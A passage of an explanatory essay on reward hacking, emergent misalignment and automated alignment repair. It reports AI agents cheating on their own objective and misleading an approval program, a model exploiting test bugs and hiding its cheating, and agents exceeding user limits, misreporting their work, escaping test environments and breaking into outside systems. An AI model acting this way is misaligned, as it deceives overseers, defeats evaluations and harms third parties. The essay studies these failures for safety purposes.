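A developer can replace a faulty benchmark, but a model trained on a faulty reward keeps what it learned. *Emergent misalignment* is broad misconduct that appears in a model although nobody trained it to behave that way. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) linked it to reward hacking in production training, the kind developers use for commercial models. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) followed this up at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Their paper, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, reports some emergent misalignment outside production training too. They published their code, data and trained models, so other researchers can check the result without relying on a developer.

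Wang and colleagues suggest that the misconduct might spread because a model that earns rewards through shortcuts may learn a general strategy of finding out what satisfies the evaluator, separately from doing the task. Their survey cites evidence that this strategy can extend to deception and concealment, and that it can survive later safety training. They conclude that ad hoc patches are not enough.

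If the survey's account is right, closing a loophole after training repairs the reward but may leave the policy with the broader habit. The designer would need to restart from an earlier version of the policy, as Wolf and colleagues did in each round of their experiment, or test the repaired model for misconduct unrelated to the original exploit. But the account is a hypothesis about the mechanism and doesn't establish how often ordinary reward hacks spread this way.

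### Automating the repairs

The researcher's work is the slowest part of many repairs. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do that work instead. The study comes from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, and the agents ran on the company's Claude Opus 4.8.

Five agents worked in parallel on one fault at a time, for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes. Separate software then scored the model on three to five benchmarks and reported the scores, and the agents tried again. The agents could not see the test questions, use benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model. A method did not count if it significantly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general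 knowledge or following instructions.

For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed:

> (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies the numbers together and takes a root. A method that closed 90%, 90% and 10% of three gaps would score 43%, compared with an ordinary average of 63%. A method that made no progress on one benchmark would score zero. The agents therefore couldn't do well by neglecting a benchmark, as an optimiser can when its proxy is a sum of terms.

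| Fault | Behaviour the benchmarks penalised | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the user's goal | 96% |
| Deception | Stating known falsehoods under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data or tool output | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's group affect the answer | 60% |
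| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Acquiring advantages covertly or harmfully | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the score on a benchmark that the agents had never optimised. The methods still helped on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and in nearly every comparison made using Petri, a tool that holds simulated conversations to provoke bad behaviour. But when the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over. Using several imperfect proxies for one fault evidently made it harder to raise the score without changing the behaviour.

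Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers for seven of the ten faults. The researchers had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers earned $150. The comparison favours the agents because the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, whereas the agents made roughly 150 attempts at each fault and could keep the best one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the best of many noisy scores also inflates the agents' result.

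In another test, closer to commercial practice, Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat stronger model, that had not received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Fixing one fault can make another worse, so this agent had to work on all ten together. A solution did not count if it significantly worsened any of them, made the model refuse more harmless requests, or made it recognise more often that it was being tested. The best solution closed 65% of the gap, against 72% for the released model. However, the agent had been optimising Petri scores, and the final comparison also used Petri. Anthropic's full training also has to deal with faults outside these ten.

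According to the earlier recursion, reviewers who find 60% of the faults and repair 80% of those can keep up with errors that grow by a factor of up to about 1.9 between reviews. Perfect repair would raise that limit only to 2.5, because 40% of the faults would remain undiscovered. Automated repair can also shorten rounds, which leaves errors less time to grow, but only for faults that somebody has already found and can measure.

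Chen and colleagues acknowledge that new or rare faults have no benchmark for an agent to optimise. Other faults may appear only when a system works for days at a time, in which case an agent can't try hundreds of half-hour repairs. They think alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. Anthropic adds that the study didn't test whether the repairs last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which might well cause a commercial model to lose them.

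The automated researchers also hacked their own objective. A monitoring system checked 1,601 records of their work and found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In ten, an agent made training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, an agent tried to mislead the program that approved its proposals. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating. None of the 39 became a reported result. The monitor relied partly on agents revealing their plans in their written reasoning, and Anthropic warns that future models might not do so.

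### A test that cheating made unreadable

The agents closed 96% of the measured gap for reward hacking in a model with about two billion parameters. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.6 Sol was still cheating on tests in June 2026, according to METR (2026), an outside organisation that measures what AI systems can do.

METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating.

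| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

*OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* (The Decoder) reports that the model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide what it had done. It had the highest cheating rate of any publicly tested model yet.

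METR's standard method counts every cheating attempt as a failure, which produced the lowest of its three estimates. That estimate may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if no exploit had been available. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest estimate puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model from Anthropic. The highest estimate corresponds to nearly seven working weeks. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR didn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

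The cheating had therefore made the inspection unreliable as well as the score. Designers need an estimate of a system's ability to tell whether it is becoming capable of new kinds of harm, and here the highest estimate was at least 24 times the lowest. METR had to rely instead on the general trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. Dharna and colleagues, whose collection of surprising behaviour includes examples from recent language models, similarly conclude that today's large models haven't solved the problem of reward hacking and can make it worse.

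### A model that OpenAI decided not to release

In late September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The Wall Street Journal broke the story, based on OpenAI's internal tests and an interview with its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at finishing complex tasks and less prone to "laziness" (stopping before the work was done), but worse at staying within the limits users set. It sometimes carried on without asking permission or used outside tools when that could be unsafe, and its reports of what it had done were less reliable.

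Jain described a trade-off. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes her as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on how it reported its work. Rewarding persistence could produce this pattern, because an agent that pushes through obstacles may treat a missing permission as another. That would resemble the contractor whose bonus for punctuality drew his effort away from careful work. But OpenAI hasn't established the cause and plans to investigate it, so we can't say that correcting for laziness caused the new fault.

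The inspection worked better than it had for GPT-4o, because this time OpenAI found the fault before the public had the model. In 2025 the company had released a model despite its testers' doubts, and then promised that concerns about deception and reliability could block a launch. In 2026 such concerns did block one. OpenAI may also have changed its procedures for other reasons, and it was under pressure after a series of security incidents.

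OpenAI found other faults much later. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* lists incidents in which OpenAI's agents had left their isolated test environments and broken into outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face and Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI also discovered more than 50 instances of its agents posting users' images to photo-sharing websites. According to Rai, OpenAI said its review of past behaviour could uncover more incidents. Stopping a release can't undo this harm, because the agents caused it during testing and internal use.

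OpenAI plans to keep the same underlying model for later versions of GPT-6, find the root cause of the faults and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. The reward will need to distinguish an agent that stayed within its permissions from one that only reported that it had.
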